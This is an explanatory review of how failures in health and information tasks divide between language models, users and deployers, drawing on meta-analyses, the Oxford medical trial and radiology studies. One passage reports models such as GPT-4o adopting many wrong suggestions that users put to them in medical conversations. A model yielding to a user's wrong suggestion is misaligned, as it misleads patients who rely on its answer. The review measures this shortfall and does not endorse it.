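# Attributing failures between model and user in human-AI information tasks

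## What counts as a model error, a user error or an interaction failure?

Many people now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a search engine, a manual or a friend who is a nurse. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that respond to questions and instructions in ordinary language. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. Sometimes a person who consults a chatbot ends up, for example, treating the wrong illness or repeating a false claim. Researchers then want to know whether the mistake came from the model's answer, the person's question, the person's interpretation of the answer, or the exchange between the two. Psychologists and engineers were asking the same question about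 pilots and autopilots in the 1990s.

A model error is a wrong answer to an adequate question. A user error is a poor question or a poor use of a good answer. An interaction failure is a wrong outcome that arises in the exchange, even though the model gave or could have given the right answer. Applying these labels to a real conversation is harder than defining them, and an invented example helps show why.

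### Five steps from need to decision

Marta flew home from a long trip four days ago, and her left calf is painful, swollen and warm. Together these signs can point to a blood clot in a deep vein, which needs urgent medical attention. Marta thinks she pulled a muscle running for her connection.

The trouble starts with her need, before she types anything. She needs to find out whether the problem with her leg is dangerous, but she wants to know how to treat a strain. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that people often cannot say precisely what they need to know, because a clear request takes some of the knowledge they are missing. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, makes the same point about patients, who leave details out of a first message partly because they don't know which ones matter.

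In her prompt, Marta asks how to treat a pulled calf muscle but doesn't mention the swelling or the flight. The prompt is underspecified, meaning it leaves out facts the model needs to answer correctly. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults worked through invented medical scenarios, most of them with an LLM's help. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the relevant information.

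The model's answer is the third step. If Marta had typed everything, including the flight, and the model had still recommended ice and rest, that would be the clearest kind of model error. Something close to this happened in the trial. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

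Then Marta has to read the answer. The model might list a strain, a cramp and, last, a clot, with a note that swelling in one leg needs urgent attention. If she stops after the first item, she misses the right answer even though it was on her screen. Readers also respond to cues that carry little information. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

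The last step is the decision, which can go wrong even when every earlier step went well. Marta may fully understand the warning and still wait until Monday because her legs have been sore before and got better.

### Errors that no single party owns

Marta didn't mention the swelling in her prompt, and the model gave sensible advice about strained muscles without asking about it. Her message was natural for somebody with no medical training, and the reply was a fair answer to it. Anyone who inspected the two separately might find no fault in either, but a doctor on the phone would probably have asked one more question and caught the problem.

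Models seldom ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When simply told to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Those models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old, but newer systems also seldom ask. Wen and colleagues removed key details from research questions and gave them to three newer systems, one built on GPT-5.4, that search the web and write long reports. Most often the systems carried on with no sign of having noticed the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead.

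Ambiguity and underspecification are different defects, though. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are several films. Marta's question has one clear meaning but lacks a fact needed to answer it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied underspecification in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems in medicine, logic and other fields that a model could solve only by asking for missing values. The models generally recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much and often stopped asking too soon.

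Failures like Marta's are also easy to miss afterwards. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call this pattern the "silent mismatch". The model addresses a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither side flags it. Potts and Sudhof had an LLM label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations it marked as failures, 79 percent contained no overt sign from the user that anything was wrong, but most of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, which gave the user no turn in which to object. Among longer conversations the share fell to 50 percent, so a company that counts complaints would still overlook many failures. When they had newer models answer a sample of the same messages, failures became much rarer but stayed mostly invisible.

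Such cases are difficult partly because existing classifications have no obvious place for them. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tended to classify the person's errors, while AI researchers have tended to classify the system's malfunctions or the resulting harms. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts 695 reported incidents by what broke down between the person and the system. The incidents involve AI agents, which are systems that take actions toward a user's goals. The paper defines interaction failure more broadly than the definition above, as any breakdown in the interaction that harms the people using or encountering the agent. Its main finding still applies to Marta's case. How a failure unfolds, and what a person can do about it, depends on how somebody set up the system as well as on the model.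 If a clinic puts the same model behind a form that asks about swelling and recent travel, Marta gets a different answer. The parties therefore include more than the user and the model. The provider builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer (here the clinic) uses it in its own service or workplace.

### Person alone, model alone, person with model

Reading a transcript shows what went wrong in one conversation. To measure the value of the model's help across many conversations, researchers compare how well the person does alone, how well the model does alone, and how well the person does with the model's help on the same task. The first two scores are called solo performance. The third is called joint performance and is based on the person's final answer.

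Two definitions follow, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use both. Write H for the person's solo score, M for the model's and J for the joint score:

- Augmentation means J > H: the person does better with help than without it.
- Synergy, or complementarity, means J > max(H, M): the pair beats whichever of the two is better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people judged hotel reviews and bird photographs with the help of an AI classifier.

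| Task | Person alone (H) | AI alone (M) | Together (J) | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes, by 14 points | No, 4 points short |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes, by 9 points | Yes, by 9 points |

Whether the hotel result counts as a success depends on the standard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats beating the unaided person as the minimum to expect. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can reach that minimum by accepting every suggestion, which makes it hard to justify involving the person unless law or ethics requires it. Many experiments can't be used to test for synergy, where the person and AI together outperform either one alone, because the researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2026) update on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*,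 had only 171 comparisons that could be used to test for synergy, compared with 1,955 for augmentation, which requires only an improvement over the person alone.

The three scores show where performance falls short, but not why. In the hotel task, people must have overturned the AI's correct verdicts more often than they fixed its wrong ones, since the AI alone would have scored higher. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are weak at a task are also weak at judging when to trust the AI.

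Failures are harder to attribute in conversation because a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, whereas the hotel classifier showed its verdict whatever the person did. When Bean and colleagues tested their models alone, they pasted in the full text of each medical scenario, but the participants had to decide which parts to pass on. A model that never asks questions isn't penalized when tested alone. Its failure to ask lowers only the joint score, where it is easy to mistake for a user error. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by separately scoring whether the model's questions gathered enough information to settle the answer and whether its answer was right. On their logic problems, the models answered correctly once they had all the missing values, so the failure was in their questioning.

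### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for the user's side comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on it, which can lead to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with it.

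Disuse shows how hard it can be to classify a failure as user error. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sore calf in a hundred hides a clot, and that a symptom checker catches nine clots in ten but also flags one harmless calf in ten. Among 1,000 users, it will flag 9 real clots and 99 harmless calves, so eleven alarms in twelve are false. A user who learns to ignore the warnings is under-relying on the checker and may one day come to serious harm, but she did not choose the threshold. Parasuraman and Riley make the general point that abuse of automation by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

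"Misuse" has a second meaning. In providers' terms and in legal arguments, it usually means use outside the permitted or intended purpose. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), which presents a method for finding risks in teams of people and machines, uses the same four words in roughly this way, based on whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended. A person can misuse a tool in one sense without misusing it in the other. A nurse who uses a licensed triage tool exactly as the contract allows, but stops checking what it tells her, misuses it only in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. If somebody asks a chatbot for a diagnosis against its terms but takes every answer to a doctor, that is misuse only in the provider's sense. Evidence that a user over-relied on a tool therefore doesn't show that the user breached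 its terms.

Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people let a machine's output replace their own search and checking. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that it produces. A commission error is following wrong machine advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. Marta makes one if a pharmacist tells her to see a doctor but she keeps stretching her leg because the chatbot told her to. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Marta makes one if she would normally have compared her two legs but doesn't because the chatbot never mentioned swelling. Telling an omission error from ignorance requires some evidence of what people notice unaided, which is why Skitka also ran a group without the automated aid. That group missed far fewer of the events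 in question. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) caution that what looks like simple user error in reading an algorithm's output is often more complicated.

### Cause, blame and remedy

Suppose Marta reaches a hospital three days late. People who argue about her case may be asking what caused the delay, who is to blame, or which change would most easily prevent another delay. These questions can have different answers.

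The usual test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. The model would probably have warned Marta if she had mentioned the swelling, and she would have mentioned it if the model had asked. Both omissions therefore pass the test and are causes.

Assigning blame also requires a view of what each party knew and ought to have done. Marta had no way of knowing that the swelling mattered. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial apparently held information back on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later. That omission plays the same causal role as Marta's, but the conduct is quite different and arguably more careful. Few people would blame the model itself, so the remaining question is whether to blame the provider or the deployer, which depends on what either could have foreseen.

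The easiest remedy may be to change a party that did nothing blameworthy, or even one that did not cause the failure. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and they conclude that AI systems for patients will need similar skills. The model would then be changed to make up for information the user left out. Wen and colleagues advise users to state the limits of their question and use precise terms, and advise builders to train systems to recognise missing information. They concede that the advice to users requires knowledge of the field that a layperson may not have. Questions from the model would also burden users, since most people who ask about a pulled muscle have one, and all of them would have to answer.

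Sometimes the fix for a failure lies with the deployer rather than the model or the user. In one conversation from the British trial, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. The model clearly caused the error, but a deployer could have prevented the harm by showing the local emergency number at the top of the screen.

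## How often do people with AI do worse than the AI alone?

When the AI is better at a task than people are, people who use it do worse on average than the AI alone, though usually better than they would unaided. The evidence comes mainly from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each a comparison between two scores, put on a common scale. An experiment that tried several versions of an AI, or measured performance in several ways, contributed more than one effect size.

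The common scale here is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A small correction keeps small samples from exaggerating the difference. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points and a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average assisted person above about 74 percent of unassisted people.

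The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. To produce it, AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the numbers and repeat the process on a schedule. The update shares almost no studies with the earlier review, but both show the same pattern.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
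| Together, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Together, compared with the better partner | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

The two intervals overlap heavily and the experiments differ, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that people got worse at using AI. Users can also improve and still fall further behind the model. If a model improves by ten points and its users improve by five, the gap grows by five points.

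Neither figure is a frequency. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, assisted people beat unassisted ones in 85 percent of the studies in the 2024 review. A negative average against the better partner doesn't imply a similar share of failures, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. Also, the better partner in some experiments was the person, not the AI.

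### What makes the difference

Splitting the 2024 results by whether the AI or the person was better alone gets closer to an answer. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by a g of 0.54, although people still gained 0.74 over their unaided scores. Where the person was better, the pair did better than either alone, with a g of 0.46. Poor judgement about when to trust the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggested as the explanation for the hotel review results, would also fit this pattern. Users of a strong AI may also do worse than it because they have few errors to correct and many right answers they could change to wrong ones, as when an AI gets 95 out of 100 questions right.

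People still do better than AI alone in some settings. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science contest in which the best AI-only entry placed ninth in a field of 29 teams. But the contest was a long project, so its result is a poor guide to tasks like looking something up.

The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did slightly better (g = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who is creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments,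 the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Diagnosing a problem or checking a claim is usually a decision task, so the figure for decision tasks is the relevant one here.

The reviews disagree about two other features, explanations from the AI and a division of labour between the partners. In the 2024 review, neither made a significant difference, but only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that both were associated with larger gains over people alone, and that dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to the stronger partner alone. They call these analyses exploratory. They tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. If the experiments that divide the work also tend to recruit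 professionals, for example, nobody can tell from the pooled data which of the two helped.

The averages need similar caution. In both reviews, sampling error explains less than 10 percent of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic or chatbot. The 54 experiments that tested generative AI alone may also be unusual, since most researchers didn't run that test. Dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

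Automated extraction adds another source of error. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

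There is very little pooled evidence for medicine alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that doctors with an LLM were 1.59 times as accurate as doctors without one, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large decline and a large improvement. Conclusions about medicine therefore still depend heavily on individual trials.

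### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran one such trial at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. Fifty American doctors, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

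The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had written it.

The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with an interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The researchers also ran GPT-4 by itself three times, and its median score was 92 percent. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without a chatbot, with an interval from 2 to 30. This lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the estimate rests on three attempts at six cases.

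Goh and colleagues suggested that prompt wording might explain the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors got no training in prompting, and eight of the 50 had never used the chatbot before. The researchers also warned against using the result to justify unsupervised AI diagnosis. Clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, so the trial didn't test whether GPT-4 could gather them.

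The trial is now dated. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that Brodeur and colleagues later found that a reasoning model outperformed doctors on several tests, some of which used real emergency-department cases. The model's higher score when working alone doesn't show how much doctors would gain from using it.

### Radiologists with an X-ray classifier

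One radiology experiment avoids the problem of prompting because its AI, an image classifier, needed no prompt. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The classifier, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and gives a probability for each of several findings.

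The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never used. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4 percent. When the radiologists could see CheXpert's predictions, their estimates were about 18 percent closer to those predictions, so they weren't ignoring the AI. The predictions improved their accuracy when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when CheXpert was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

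To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. It works with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the sources perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. A prediction that would multiply the odds by 10 if taken at face value therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26 ≈ 1.8).

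Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it can't explain why advice would do harm, because a person who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up better off. The harm came from the radiologists' second error, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition appears in one X-ray in ten, and the AI gives a particular image a 30 percent chance of showing it. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already noticed a clear shadow, and the AI usually gives images with such a shadow a 60 percent chance, then 30 percent is evidence against it. A radiologist who forgets that both readings come from the same image becomes more confident when they should become less confident. In 22.5 percent of the assessments, the AI's prediction switched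 between being evidence for and against the condition once the researchers accounted for the radiologist's own reading. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy in those cases. So a person can rely too little on an AI overall and still follow it in the wrong cases.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital using a tool like CheXpert should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The radiologists did better than CheXpert on the images it was unsure about. The researchers leave open whether the same advice would hold for generative AI.

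In a more recent experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people again gave AI advice too little weight, which supports part of the explanation. But habits may change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied the clinical use of an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs, and found that disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply after its introduction. More agreement doesn't guarantee more accuracy, but it suggests that behaviour seen in an experiment may not last for years.

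### Did the user spoil a good answer?

When a joint score falls below the AI's solo score, people often infer that the AI had the right answer and the user threw it away. For questions with right and wrong answers, the gap between the AI's solo score M and the joint score J is the difference between two shares:

M − J = (share the AI alone gets right and the pair gets wrong) − (share the AI alone gets wrong and the pair gets right)

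Suppose the AI alone gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the pair gets 85. The pair must have gotten at least five questions wrong that the AI alone got right, and more if it also corrected some of the AI's mistakes (twelve, for example, if it corrected seven). A radiologist using an X-ray classifier saw the correct prediction in those cases and still reached a wrong conclusion, but a chatbot user may never have seen the correct answer, because the model gave it to the researchers.

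What's missing is a fourth score, A, for the quality of the answers that the model actually gave to users. The gap then splits in two:

M − J = (M − A) + (A − J)

The first part of the loss occurs before the answer reaches the user, because the prompt was poor or the model failed to ask for what it needed. The second part occurs afterwards, and only this part can count as spoiling a good answer. Researchers can't separate the two parts using only the three usual scores. They also need the conversations, which Bean and colleagues kept in their trial of the British public.

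Blaming the user on the basis of M and J alone therefore assumes that the model received the same input in both conditions. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the model received the complete case and a polished prompt when it worked alone, but only what the doctors chose to type when it worked with them. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots for clinical decision-making*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined the chat logs to see whether this difference mattered. They had usable logs and scores for 95 cases from that trial and 158 from a related trial about treatment decisions. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, others pasted parts of it or summarised it, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine.

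Siden and colleagues expected doctors who gave the chatbot more information to score higher, but no input style was associated with higher scores than the others. This counts against the idea that the doctors fell short only because they left information out, but it doesn't prove that they failed to use good answers. The doctors chose their own input styles and may have pasted in the cases they found hardest. The researchers also didn't check how accurate the chatbot's replies were, so A remains unknown even for the doctors who pasted everything.

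The inference also assumes that the AI and the pair were doing the same task. Goh and colleagues' graders gave points for each relevant finding. A doctor with an hour for six cases has good reason to be brief, while a chatbot can write at length in seconds. GPT-4's lead may therefore partly reflect fuller answers rather than better diagnoses. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers the average may be worth keeping involved if they catch rare but very serious errors.

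Finally, the AI's solo score has to come from a realistic test. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) showed how much the test method matters. It used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Paid participants answered them with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The researchers then tested each model alone in two ways. In one, the model could reply only with the letter of an option, as on many public leaderboards. In the other, it could write freely, and a second model picked out its final answer.

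The letter-only scores differed from the joint scores by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. Both comparisons used the same people and conversations, so about half of the apparent gap came from how the researchers tested the models. Even the free-text test favored the model alone, because it included the full question and every option, which users often didn't provide.

The remaining gap varied with the model. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to two opposing effects. Users made the questions more ambiguous, which lowered accuracy with both models, but they also caught some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them. Across all the subjects, GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone. The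 lead shrank to 9 points among people who used the chatbot from the start, and to 5 among people who first tried the question themselves.

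## Where does a correct answer get lost between model and user?

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a trial with members of the British public that measured the losses both before and after the model's answer. They searched the conversations for correct answers to calculate A, the score for what the model told its users.

### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student developing a severe headache on a night out, and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged these into one list of acceptable answers per scenario. Every scenario included irrelevant details, because real patients have to work out for themselves which facts matter.

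Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most participants worked through two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

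For each scenario, participants chose among five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant, and their answer counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each model alone as well.

Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, puts the control group's rate at 47 percent. People in the control group had the internet, so the trial compares a chatbot with ordinary searching, not with no help.

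### Losses on either side of the model's answer

The conversations make it possible to split the fall for each model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition (M) | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one during the conversation (A) | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer (J) | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
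| Lost before the answer appears (M − A) | 29.0 points | 32.2 points | 17.6 points |
| Lost afterwards (A − J) | over 31.2 points | over 32.5 points | over 38.7 points |

In the text, Bean and colleagues give only an upper limit for the users' final rate in all three groups, so the last row shows minimum losses. For every model, at least half of the fall came after the model had named a relevant condition. The result is often described differently. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes the fall largely to laypeople giving incomplete or misrepresented information. That can account for much of the loss before the model names a relevant condition, but the loss afterwards needs another explanation.

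Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when tested alone, yet it named a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations. Even so, its users listed the fewest relevant conditions, between 0.34 and 0.43 per response, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o. These intervals overlap slightly, so the order may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that users benefited from being shown a relevant condition more often.

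The scoring rule may exaggerate both losses. One match is enough for an answer to count as correct, so a longer list has more chances of being right. If each condition named had a 34 percent chance of being on the doctors' list, independently of the others, an answer with five conditions would be right about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.66⁵ ≈ 0.87). Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. If the models wrote longer lists when they worked alone, part of their lead came from length rather than better judgement. Participants could have copied every condition the model mentioned without losing marks, but they may not have known that.

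### What went wrong before the answer appeared

The first loss can't come from a simple lack of medical knowledge, because the same models named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario. An obvious possible cause is missing information in the user's message. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with partial information. Users mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. One user with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain but left out its location, severity and frequency, all of which can point to gallstones.

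The sample is small, with only thirty conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. If they are typical, the share of all conversations that began with partial information could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent. An incomplete first message also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the count of such messages can't be converted directly into points lost.

The models contributed to the first loss too. In two of the 30 conversations, the model's first suggestion was right, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused its reply on a minor term in the user's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Some users also asked leading questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

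A leading question affects some models more than others. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong suggestion during a medical conversation. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, adopted 15 to 53 percent of wrong suggestions, depending on the question set. The newer GPT-5.2 adopted 4 to 21 percent, and it still accepted about nine in ten correct suggestions, so it wasn't just ignoring the user. A patient who asks whether her chest pain is stress may therefore get a wrong answer from one model and a right one from another.

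GPT-4o gave opposite advice on the two similar messages about bleeding around the brain, and this case is hard to classify. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. If that detail made the difference, the other user left out an important fact. But the symptoms both users described can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the advice to lie down in a dark room was poor for either message. The model could also have asked how the headache began.

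Experts can disagree about what went wrong in a transcript. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated how well the models communicated in 12 of the Oxford conversations. One expert took a model's failure to reply for a technical fault, while the other called it "hostile". Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants because the models had stopped responding, so a technical fault was quite possible.

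### What happened to the answers that did appear

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of those suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 percent were on the list. Users were therefore only slightly better at picking out relevant conditions than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

The user chose a wrong answer when the right one was there, but this error is hard to attribute to the user alone. About two in three of the model's suggestions were wrong by the doctors' standard, and the user had come to the model because they couldn't tell which conditions were likely. Bean and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to convey information and expect large gains from models that communicate better. The data fit that reading but don't prove it, because nobody tested whether the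 same users would have chosen better from a clearer answer.

"Mentioned" is also a generous standard. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the names of conditions from each conversation, and a relevant condition counted wherever it appeared, even if it was in the last line of a long reply or the model later moved on to something else. The second loss therefore includes users who never noticed the right condition, users who noticed it but didn't believe it, and users who believed it until the model changed course. In the last case, the model would be at least partly at fault, even though the loss came after a correct answer.

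Some users rescued conversations that had started badly. In one conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user steered it back and reached the right conclusion.

### When the model alone is also wrong

The models were much weaker at choosing the right place for treatment, which matters more than naming the illness. Given the full scenario, they chose the best course of action in 56.3 percent of cases on average (GPT-4o 64.7 percent, Command R+ 55.5 percent, Llama 3 48.8 percent). A user who described every symptom perfectly to Llama 3 and followed its advice exactly could still expect to be wrong about half the time.

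Fewer than 44.2 percent of responses from people using the models had the right course of action, about the same as in the control group. The models alone fell almost 44 points short of a perfect score, and involving a user lowered the score by at least another 12 points. These figures don't divide the failures exactly between model and user, because users must have got some scenarios right that the models got wrong. But they show that much of the failure would remain even if nothing were lost in the conversation. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and people using it was small enough to be due to chance.

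Newer models don't clearly solve this. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each, with a choice of emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model was right 78 percent of the time, and newer models did no better overall than older ones. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. The chatbot was right on 93 percent of routine cases but recommended slower care than necessary in 51.6 percent of emergencies.

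*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format partly determines how many failures researchers find. An OpenAI spokesperson said the ChatGPT Health test didn't reflect typical use, because the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). That objection is reasonable for tests that allow only one message, but people in the Oxford trial could write as many messages as they liked, and they still did worse than the models that received everything at once.

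Models can also struggle with cases from real patients. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and turned the doctors' replies into checklists. They discarded any case where the patient had supplied half or less of the information needed. GPT-5.2, the best of the 38 models they tested, earned 39.2 percent of the available points. A sensible answer can miss several items on a checklist, so this isn't an accuracy rate. But between 35 and 48 percent of the failures came from not fitting medical knowledge to the particular patient, such as someone whose other illness rules out the usual drug. Some of the cases they kept still lacked relevant facts, so missing information may explain part of the low score.

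### The cost of missing facts

Researchers can measure how much a missing fact worsens a model's answer by entering the information themselves, without a user. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* did this with the records of 160 patients with lower back pain. The researchers first entered only each patient's main complaint, and then the answers to a structured questionnaire.

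| | Main complaint only | With questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 75.6% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.4% | 90.6% |

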